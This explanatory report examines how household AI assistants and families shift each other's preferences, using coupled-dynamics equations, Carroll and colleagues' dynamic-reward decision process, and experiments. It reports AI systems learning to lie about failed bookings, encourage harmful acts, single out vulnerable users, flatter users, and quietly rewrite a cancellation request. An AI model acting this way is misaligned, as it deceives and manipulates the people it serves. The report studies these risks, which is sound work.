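None of these trials randomly assigned shared homes to an AI assistant, and the longest of the AI experiments lasted eight weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), reports dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, but its finding that AI can outperform human experts comes from short text conversations. Researchers would need a randomised trial lasting several years to learn how far an assistant changes a family's preferences over that time.

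Short trials are consistent with a wide range of long-term effects. Suppose an assistant shifts a preference by 1 point every eight weeks, the size of the covert effect that Velez and colleagues measured. If the shifts add up, they come to 13 points after two years. But if only 40% of any shift survives each month, roughly as in the GPT-4o experiment, most of each shift fades before the next one arrives, and the total never rises much above 1.2 points. How much the family changes would depend mainly on how long each shift lasts.

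## A model of family and assistant adapting to each other

The assistant keeps revising its picture of the family while it shifts the family's preferences. Adding up shifts of equal size, as if the assistant pushed equally hard each time, leaves out that half of the process. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, describes both changes with a pair of equations. The paper is mainly about whole societies, but the core of its model concerns one user and one assistant, so it is easy to apply to a family and its dinners.

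### The two equations

Suppose a single number, V, describes how the invented family wants to eat, from 0 for delivery every night to 1 for cooking every night. The assistant's user model, M, is its estimate of V on the same scale. A third number, E, stands for the arrangement that would best suit the family's current circumstances, such as its working hours and budget. In each round of use, M and V change as follows:

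M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α · (M(t) − V(t)) + w · (E(t) − V(t))

Here t counts the rounds. The learning rate, λ, is the share of the distance to V that the user model covers in one round. The influence strength, α, is the share of the same distance that the family's preferences move toward the user model. For example, if the user model shows a preference for delivery, the assistant will keep suggesting it, and each easy evening may leave the parents slightly less keen to cook. The weight w measures how strongly circumstances change the family's preferences. If one parent starts finishing work at three o'clock, cooking becomes easier and the family may gradually come to want it more, whatever the assistant suggests.

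The distance between V and M is the alignment gap. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume an assistant that follows its user model closely also influences people more. They acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual.

The full model adds random changes in what people want and a pull towards their friends' views. The simulation had 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with each user's values represented by 60 numbers. The pull towards M resembles one in a 1990 model by Friedkin and Johnsen, in which people stay partly anchored to their first opinion. In the newer model, the anchor moves because the assistant keeps learning.

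### Meeting in the middle

The simplest case leaves out circumstances by setting w to zero. Tomašev and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their equations. Suppose the family wants to cook every night (V = 1) and the assistant's user model starts by assuming delivery (M = 0). If α and λ are both 0.1, V falls to 0.9 after one round and M rises to 0.1. After ten rounds they are about 0.55 and 0.45, and both approach 0.5 over time.

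They meet at 0.5 because each round moves the family by α times the gap and the user model by λ times the gap in the opposite direction, which keeps λV + αM constant. This sum starts at 0.1, so when V and M are equal, both must be 0.5. From this starting position, the meeting point is always λ / (α + λ). If the influence strength is only 0.02, the two settle at about 0.83.

In both cases the alignment gap falls from 1 to 0. A developer who checked how well the assistant predicted what the family wanted would see steady improvement and eventually a perfect score. But half of that improvement comes from the family moving towards the assistant when the influence is stronger, and a sixth when it is weaker.

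The outcome changes if circumstances exert any pull. Suppose cooking every night suits the family (E = 1) and w is 0.05, with α and λ still at 0.1. The family's preference drops to about 0.65 after ten rounds, then climbs to about 0.95 after 100 and eventually returns to 1, and the user model follows it. Whenever w is above zero and circumstances stay fixed, both sides end up at E. This is because the user model stops moving only when it matches the family's preference, and at that point the assistant no longer pulls on the family.

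Whether a shift lasts therefore depends on whether anything outside the assistant pulls the family back. The household budget probably does this for dinners, but an equivalent for taste in music is less obvious.

### Following circumstances that keep changing

A family's circumstances rarely stay fixed for years. Suppose E moves by a fixed amount v each round. The paper's default v is 0.002, so if a round is one evening, the ideal arrangement would take 500 evenings to move from constant delivery to constant cooking. After a while, the family and the user model both move at this speed, each some distance behind E.

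The user model moves by λ times the gap each round, so the gap must equal v / λ. The family feels two opposing pulls. Circumstances draw it forward by w times its lag, which is its distance behind E, while the assistant holds it back by α times the gap. The difference between these has to equal v, which gives:

lag = (α + λ) · v / (λ · w)

With λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the gap is 0.02. If the assistant has no influence, the family's lag is 0.04. At α = 0.1, the assistant pulls the family back by 0.002 a round, as fast as circumstances are moving, so the lag doubles to 0.08. At α = 0.4, the lag reaches 0.20.

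The gap is 0.02 in all three cases because α does not appear in its formula. The gap depends on how fast circumstances change and how fast the assistant learns. It does not show how much the assistant is holding the family back, so a developer who wants to measure that influence needs other tests.

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same formulas and prove that, under steady change, a stronger influence always worsens the fit with circumstances. Faster learning reduces the harm. With α at 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.20 to 0.07. But a fast learner is more likely to mistake a visitor's wishes for the family's, as the Nest thermostat did. The researchers also warn that rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth.

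The lag grows further if the assistant filters some of what the family learns about its options. In an extension of the model that includes this filtering, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18 if half of what the parents hear about recipes, prices and restaurants reflects the user model. The gap stays at 0.02.

### Sudden changes and the trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes, which they call shocks. They moved E by 0.8 and counted the rounds until people's average utility, a score for how well their values fitted their circumstances, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as influence increased, and the delay rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

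A shock to the family might be a new job that gives one parent time to cook. Suppose both the family and the user model have settled on delivery when E jumps from 0 to 1. Using the equations with the same λ and w as before, we can calculate how long the family takes to move 90% of the way from delivery to cooking.

To work out how much people would use the assistant in the meantime, Tomašev and colleagues make the probability of use depend on the gap:

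P(use) = exp(−γ · gap²)

The parameter γ determines how sharply people reduce their use of an assistant that misjudges them. At the default value of 5, they always use it when there is no gap and use it about 29% of the time when the gap is 0.5.

| Influence strength α | Lag under steady change | Gap under steady change | Rounds to cover 90% of the distance after a shock | Lowest use after the shock |
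|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 45 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 98 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 240 | 96% |

The most influential assistant keeps the family from a better arrangement the longest, yet the family hardly reduces its use. Because the family's wishes change slowly, the assistant's user model stays close to them and its suggestions keep feeling right. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. People judge the assistant by how well it matches them, so they have no reason to stop using it when both they and the assistant have fallen behind.

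Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users, makes the trap harder to escape. The model represents it with a number s between 0 and 1 and multiplies γ by (1 − s), so that people notice less of the mismatch. At s = 0.8, a gap of 0.5 reduces use to 78%, compared with 29% without sycophancy.

Experiments support parts of this account. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. They found assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but a matching personality made little or no difference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.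 Neither experiment tested whether this trust keeps people's preferences from changing over months, which matters most for a household.

The equations also leave out the effect of use on influence. Tomašev and colleagues describe a loop in which a good match builds trust, trust increases use, and use increases influence, but they keep α constant however much people use the assistant. When the family begins at 1 and the user model at 0, the formula puts initial use below 1%, yet the assistant still influences the family at full strength. If influence fell in proportion to use, the family would settle at about 0.78 instead of 0.5. But an assistant that people rarely use can't learn much either. If learning slowed by the same proportion, the family and the user model would meet at 0.5 again, only much later.

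### Slow recovery and permanent lock-in

In this model, lock-in means slow recovery rather than permanent change. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system is stable for any positive values of α, λ and w, so the family always recovers eventually from a single shock.

Some of the paper's language is stronger than this. One simulation followed two populations for 150 rounds, with a very large shock at round 30, and the researchers describe the strongly influenced population (α = 0.5) as trapped. With the default values for λ and w, however, the equations imply that this population was still moving and would have covered about 63% of the distance by the end of the run, compared with 94% for the weakly influenced population (α = 0.1). But if circumstances keep changing, the lag never disappears, and even a two-year delay is long for a family with a six-year-old.

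Permanent lock-in can arise under different assumptions. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a system that offers several options, learns from the ones people pick, and bases its next offers on what it has learned. In the model, people also grow fonder of whatever they see most. If the system learns only from these picks, it can end up offering a single option, and an option with a large enough early lead will win. For example, a family that happened to choose Thai food for dinner often in the first weeks might end up being offered, and wanting, little else.

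Nothing in this model draws people back as E does. The closest equivalent is outside data, such as meals chosen by families who don't use the system. When Wei and colleagues mix in enough of it, the system reaches the same end point wherever it began. They tested the mathematics on image generators and GPT-2, an early language model, so their results are weak evidence of how strongly real families would drift. Personalisation may not prevent convergence either. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who use AI and finds that personalised systems lead each writer to a separate stable point instead of a shared one.

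Real assistants have also shown a form of lock-in. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six language models spend ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conclusion they had been reaching, such as an offer to take Alex back. The models failed to provide it in 73 of 270 attempts. The number of requested messages each model wrote ranged from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could retest wrote every message requested.

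Yang then tested what happens when an assistant quietly changes a request. In an invented investment scenario, 60 people asked for a letter cancelling their investment, and a scripted assistant wrote one that only suspended it. Forty-five people sent the letter, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. Some of the other senders may have come to prefer suspension.

A household assistant could do the same if a parent asked it to cancel a weekly food delivery and it held off because the family had always enjoyed it. The family would keep eating the same dinners even though its wishes had changed. The equations don't cover this kind of lock-in, because Tomašev and colleagues assume that the assistant carries out each request faithfully and affects only what people come to want.

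### How strong the pulls might be

The researchers chose the values of α, λ and w for their simulations and did not estimate them from people. They also don't say how long a round lasts. The family in the table with α = 0.1 takes about three months to adjust to the new job if a round is a day, and nearly two years if it is a week.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people and a chatbot each changed position during a debate. Most of the 266 participants debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against their view. The chatbot's position moved by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, or 1.5 when it had personal information about the user. In those two conditions, people moved only 0.12 and 0.18 points more than a comparison group who read a fixed statement, and neither difference was statistically significant.

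If these figures reflect the ratio of α to λ, influence is about a tenth as strong as learning, and the family that began at 1 would settle at about 0.9 rather than 0.5. Given the uncertainty, the ratio could be almost 0.4, which would put the family at about 0.72. The comparison is also loose, because a chatbot that concedes an argument isn't building a lasting user model, and people may hold their views on public controversies more firmly than their plans for dinner. Still, the experiment suggests that equal values of α and λ exaggerate the influence of a single conversation.

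An assistant can learn a user's preferences quickly when developers design it to. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on its exchanges with a user. After 50 interactions, the trained model matched the user's preferences better than the original more than 85% of the time. When those preferences changed, it quickly reversed what it had learned.

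How far people drift back once an assistant stops influencing them seems to depend on the subject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), opinions had shifted by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation with AI, but the shift was only 1.9 points when researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, reports that shifts in people's moral judgements grew slightly stronger over two weeks. A single value of w is therefore unlikely to fit everything a family cares about.

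The pull towards M also has the same strength however often the family has had the same meal. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes evidence that people come to like what they see more often. In research on advertising and audiovisual content, each extra exposure raised ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. But the paper also discusses hedonic adaptation, in which people enjoy something less as they get used to it. Four takeaways in a row might make the family long for home cooking, but the equations have no term for this effect.

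### What counts as best, and who is pulling

The model measures harm as distance from E, so it assumes that adapting to circumstances is good for people. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some social changes, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful, and that an anchor to older values could then protect people. Similarly, if a parent has to take on evening shifts, E may move towards delivery, but the family might still want help to keep cooking. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant not to write complete code. The programmer later asked for it anyway, and was delighted when the assistant refused.

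A single number also hides conflicts among one person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values, which can change at different speeds and conflict with each other. A parent may want delivery tonight and still think of the family as one that cooks. The full model could store these as separate numbers, but α would apply equally to all of them.

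The basic equations also assume that the assistant can pull people only towards its record of their past. But in the dinner example, "delivery first" was the developer's default and had nothing to do with the family's history. Tomašev and colleagues consider a similar case in an extension where the user model also moves towards a fixed target set by the developer. They have in mind published principles for how an AI system should behave, but the target could also be a sales goal, and training could create a target that nobody chose.

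Suppose cooking every night suits the family best, but the target is constant delivery and pulls on the user model as strongly as learning does (0.1). With α at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the family settles at 0.5, and its circumstances can no longer bring it all the way back while the target remains. Commercial targets like this can influence choices, at least for single purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, even though the researchers had warned them and labelled the products as sponsored.

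### One assistant and several people

Each simulated user has a personal assistant, whereas a household shares one. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), training with a single user gives a model no rule for settling conflicts between users, so it may favour whoever speaks most often or most assertively.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system with many users, though it covers beliefs about facts. The system learns from people's beliefs and repeats them back. Each person treats the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person said earlier. A family could become convinced that everyone in it loves Thai food, even if some don't. In the model, the group becomes confident of something false if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the number of people, how much the system trusts each person, and how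 much each person trusts the system. With four people, this happens when trust in both directions is above one half.

The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found lasting drops in the variety of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT after new versions came out, but in some cases variety increased over time.

The dinner equations show how unevenly the assistant could affect a family. Suppose one parent places every order and prefers delivery, the other three people would rather cook, and the assistant learns only from the parent who orders. The user model begins at 0, which matches that parent's preference, and stays there. With α at 0.1 and no pull from circumstances, the other three people's preferences fall from 1 to below 0.1 within 22 rounds. The assistant has changed what three of the four people want, even though the gap between its user model and the parent it learns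 from has been zero throughout.

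## How training objectives can reward changing the family

In the dinner equations, the assistant changes a family's preferences as a side effect and earns no reward for doing so. Developers can accidentally reward such changes. Suppose they train an assistant to collect as much approval as possible over several months, and families who like delivery approve more often than families who like cooking. Training will then favour any behaviour that turns cooks into delivery customers.

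### Drift without a reward

Some drift happens without any reward. Yao argues that a chatbot's picture of a user would drift a little even if the user were rational and gave it very little to misinterpret, and calls this structural drift.

Assistants can also hold on to old preferences because they track changes badly. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out someone's current preference from months of conversation in which a life event changes a preference they stated earlier. All 25 leading models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Every model also chose the outdated preference in more than 25% of its mistakes, the share expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong answers. Nothing rewarded the models for these mistakes, so poor tracking is the most likely cause.

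Better memory should reduce errors of this kind, but it wouldn't remove a reward for influence. It might even help an assistant earn that reward, because knowing a family well gives the assistant more ways to change their minds. The LessWrong forum post *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* treats rewarded influence as a special case of reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score.

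### A decision process in which people change

Researchers usually describe this sort of training with a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes total reward over a number of steps called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

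Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as what is in the fridge
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge an action
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
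- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

The fourth part allows one action to change both the fridge and the family's tastes. The fifth allows one dinner to have several scores, since the family may resent a takeaway by its spring preferences but enjoy it by its autumn ones. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function a person could come to have. In that case, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts before a computer can look for the best policy.

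One definition of influence uses a policy of always doing nothing as the baseline. A system influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have under that policy, which is close to what this report calls an induced shift. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. The definition is deliberately broad and includes accidental side effects, so a system can have such an "incentive" without planning to change anyone.

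### Bob and the third step

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. The normal Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, and scores showing them at −100, while the conspiracist Bob always wants to see them and scores showing them at +100.

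Suppose training adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points because the normal Bob judges it. The second gains 100, which brings the total back to zero, and the third brings it to 100. If doing nothing scores zero, influence breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after the third. Giving 10 points a step for doing nothing makes little difference, since doing nothing then leads by 20 to 0 after two steps but trails by 30 to 100 after three. The best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

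A sceptic could object that if Bob hated the prospect, his −100 should be far more negative when the horizon is long. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracist Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep giving more extreme scores in response to each other. Adding up the scores also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

We also can't tell from the rewards alone whether the influence is bad. In another example with the same mathematical structure, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and object to influencing Bob, though a formula based only on the rewards would give the same result for both.

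### The same sums for dinner

Suppose that each week the invented family's assistant either waits until somebody asks for help or pushes delivery every evening. A family that wants to cook scores a week of waiting at 1 and a week of pushing at −2. After one week of pushing, the family prefers delivery. It then scores a week of waiting at −1 and another week of pushing at 3, because one "yes" produces a meal. A week of waiting brings back the taste for cooking. Real families change far more slowly, but the arithmetic is the same.

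| Weeks | Total score if the assistant waits | Total score if it pushes delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 |

Pushing delivery pays from the third week. It does so because the family that likes delivery is easier to please.

An assistant that was better at helping the family cook would gain less from pushing delivery. Suppose it could also send a quick recipe with a shopping list, which the cooking family scores at 2 a week. The total score from pushing delivery would then only catch up in the fifth week and would be higher in the sixth, by 13 to 12. Developers can therefore weaken the incentive to change the family by making the assistant serve it better as it is, though some incentive remains over a long enough period.

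### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose when preferences can change. The table applies each to the dinner example, without the recipe option, for a family that starts out wanting to cook. H is the last step, and θ* is a cognitive state the developer picks.

| Objective | What training maximises | Best policy over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
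| Real-time reward | Σ R_θt, using each week's preferences to judge that week | Push delivery |
| Final reward | Σ R_θH, using the preferences at the end to judge every week | Push delivery |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ0, using the preferences at the start to judge every week | Wait |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ R_θ, using the preferences the family would have had each week if the assistant had done nothing | Wait |
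| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θt, but only among policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Wait |
| Myopic reward | R_θt for the coming week alone | Wait |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ*, using one chosen set of preferences to judge every week | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | A policy that no version of the family ranks below doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for everyone | Wait |

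Most of these objectives look safe here, but an assistant that waits is doing nothing, and people buy assistants to do things for them. These objectives also fail in other cases.

**Real-time reward** is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. Bob's case shows the main problem. The objective can even favour influence that every version of a person rejects. Suppose a person who hasn't been influenced gives the system a score of 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Once influenced, they give the same actions 25 and 20. They prefer doing nothing in both cases, but their scores are higher after being influenced, so the system gets more reward by influencing them at every step except the last. An assistant could also get more reward by making a family less demanding.

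Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because they usually score each recommendation by how the user reacts at the time. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in live tests, training on users' own feedback signals raised watch time by 0.61%, while training with a separate reward model raised it by 0.54%. It argues that user signals are harder to game because they directly reflect real preferences. User signals may be harder to game than a faulty reward model, but they offer no protection if the system changes the preferences themselves.

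**Final reward** lets people score the whole experience at the end, when they can often judge it better, but it ignores any earlier objections. With the dinner numbers, pushing delivery wins 3 to 1 even over a single week, because the family judges the week after changing its mind.

Standard RLHF partly resembles this objective because raters judge a response after reading it, when a flattering or confident answer may already have swayed them. But the raters are usually paid strangers, so the training rewards influence over them rather than over the family that later uses the assistant.

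**Initial reward** leads to lock-in because it ignores every later change of mind, and the system can still gain by causing one. Suppose a developer learns the family's preferences during a hectic month in which everybody wants delivery, then freezes them. When work calms down and the parents want to cook again, the frozen reward function still scores a week of delivery at 3 and a week without it at −1. The best policy is to keep pushing delivery, and the score improves if that revives the family's taste for it. Similarly, if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when training began and later abandoned those beliefs, the best policy would be to convert him back.

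Retraining the assistant from time to time may not help, because if it has kept the family fond of delivery, they will state the same preference again.

An assistant trained to serve a person's original preferences can still move the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy, so the assistant encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant continues because the original Derek would have approved.

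**Natural-shift reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by updating the standard as the person's preferences would have changed without the assistant. If the six-year-old would have grown to like spicier food anyway, the objective rewards the assistant for serving it, but the assistant gains nothing by creating a new taste. Developers have to estimate what preferences would have been without the assistant. Even with a perfect estimate, the objective can fail people, because their natural development isn't always good for them. A family that would have drifted into eating takeaways anyway would get no help resisting. The objective still pushes Derek to become a poet, because he would have kept that ambition without the assistant.

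Under **constrained real-time reward**, the assistant must not influence what people want, and within that limit it serves their current wishes as well as it can. But almost anything useful changes people a little. If the assistant taught the teenager to make an omelette and the teenager began to enjoy cooking, it would break the rule. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this objective allows the assistant only to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran suggest a looser rule that limits both the total change a system may cause and the change at each step.

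**Myopic reward** counts only the next step, so the system isn't rewarded for accepting a loss now in exchange for a later gain. It would not turn the normal Bob into a conspiracist, but it would keep feeding the conspiracist Bob's preferences because it follows whatever preferences are already there. The system is also less capable, because some useful plans take several steps to pay off.

**Privileged reward** treats one set of preferences as correct, such as the preferences people would have if they were better informed. The system behaves well if that set is the right one, but someone has to choose it. In the dinner example, that means deciding whether the family's real preferences are the ones it has when it cooks or the ones it has when it orders in. Derek's case is also a problem, because a system that serves his ambition can still lead him to give it up.

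**Unambiguous desirability** permits influence as long as every version of the person prefers the outcome to having no system. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. In the dinner example, this objective rules out pushing delivery, because the cooking family would score it below waiting. It would allow the quick recipe if the delivery-loving family scored a week of recipes at 0, since both versions of the family would then prefer the recipe to waiting. The objective's weakness is that one dissenting version can block any option, which often leaves doing nothing as the only choice.

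Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They assume that the developer already knows every reward function and how each action changes it, so better data would not solve the problem. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in ordinary use. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count, and hope AI assistants can do the same.

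### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Converting Bob is rewarded only from the third step, so an obvious remedy is to train systems to plan no more than two steps ahead. This removes some incentives, because a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, such as slowly persuading a family that cooking is a waste of time. It also leaves less time to make up for the reward lost at the start.

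A theorem in the paper covers the opposite case, a very long horizon. It assumes that the person has two possible reward functions, that actions have deterministic results, and that the change from one reward function to the other can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than the best possible without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. In the dinner example, the averages are 3 with the change and 1 without it, and the total scores follow the same pattern even though the family can change back.

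But a short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. Clickbait gets clicks at first but makes people trust a site less over time. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that optimizes further ahead can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, a household assistant might announce a "tonight only" discount every evening. The family would order the first few times and then stop believing it, but a developer who scored each evening separately would never count that loss of trust.

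A longer training horizon may discourage clickbait, but it may also give the system enough time to learn that forming a habit in the family brings more reward.

It isn't always clear how far ahead a system is optimizing. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to choose whichever reply is predicted to lead to the most use over the coming month. Although the assistant chooses one reply at a time, each prediction already includes the effects of later replies. If the developer repeatedly deploys the assistant, collects new data and updates the predictions, the result approaches what training it to maximize use over the whole month would have produced. Carroll and colleagues prove this for recommender systems, assuming the predictions are accurate. They expect real predictions to be much less reliable, which should weaken the effect.

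### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when trained on user approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of ratings, they updated the model and had it talk to more users.

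In one setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users in a therapy-style chat wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

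The setting most like Bob's involved people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed it so that anyone who tried it would enjoy it and might therefore rate the chatbot more highly. Training made the chatbot leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it does show that a model can learn to change what people do when this leads to better ratings.

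*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes a test in a therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved harmfully only with them. A household assistant's memory contains the same kind of clues, such as who is lonely or who rarely says no. If a developer trained one model on feedback from millions of homes, the model could in principle learn a tactic that works in a small number of them, and the averages across all homes would barely change.

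The remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, the model remained harmful even when up to 75% of its training data came from standard safety datasets. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the travel setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language often showed no difference between the trained and untrained models.

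The experiment gives less support to the theory about horizons. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, they found no clear increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. The results also came from small models and simulated users, although larger models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Much of what the models learned was how to get good ratings from users whose preferences had not changed.

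### What developers have found with real users

Meta has since trained chatbots on the reactions of real people, using the heart emoji that they can attach to Meta AI's replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its predictions to the existing scores for helpfulness and safety.

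In a live test with randomly assigned users, giving heart reactions a small weight in training raised the rate at which people gave them by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further under the larger weight. When training went too far, the chatbot kept ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to prompt hearts in a way that had little to do with being useful.

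A second Meta project had engagement as its stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested each new public version against the existing one for seven days. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them.

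Paid annotators supplied most of the reward because the team considered users' signals too noisy. The team still used two of those signals to help select training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. Each training step optimised a single reply, but the team judged each version by a week of use and built the next one from new conversations. This loosely resembles the repeated retraining that can turn a myopic system into a far-sighted one. Whether it had that effect here is unknown, because the team measured engagement and did not test whether users' preferences had changed.

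Approval may also reward replies that weaken people's own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over value judgements or personal decisions. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were higher for topics such as relationships and lifestyle, which often come up at home.

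In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me". A model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply, and some people may want to defer to an AI. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings alone would risk rewarding conversations that people later regret.

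The live tests at Meta had proper comparison groups, so they show that the new models caused people to react or engage more. But higher engagement can mean better service, a stronger habit or a new want. A team that measured only a week of engagement could not have detected the split between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

### What is known about household assistants

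An outsider would need to know what an assistant's developer scores, over what period, and whether the scores come from households or paid raters to tell which of the eight objectives the assistant resembles. Amazon's statements about its training data provide only part of this information, because they don't include the score that training maximises for Alexa+.

The older Alexa method that learned from rephrased requests comes close to the myopic objective because it judged each short session on its own, treating silence as approval. Training of this kind gives an assistant little reward for changing a family over several months, but the assistant would still serve a habit it had already created.

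Anything further about today's assistants is inference. Amazon has an interest in rising use and sales, so it would be natural for the company to prefer versions of its assistant that increase either. If it does, it could end up favouring versions that influence families, without training any model to seek that influence. A team that compares ten versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most grocery orders has selected for whatever produced those orders, including any new habits in the family. Meta's work on its AI characters shows that a large company can run this kind of process on a chat product, but an entertainment companion and an assistant that runs a home may have quite different goals.

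A family that feels pestered can unplug the speaker or cancel its subscription, so a company that wants to keep customers for years also has a commercial reason not to bait them into short-term engagement. This protects families from influence they notice and dislike, but it does much less for a family that has come to like the result, such as regular takeaways.

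## When a changed preference stops being a fair guide

If a family has come to like regular takeaways, its orders, ratings and answers will all show it. Whether there is still reason to object depends on how the family came to like them. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1980s about which ways of acquiring a preference make it a worse guide to how others should treat the person.

### Misreports and compromised preferences

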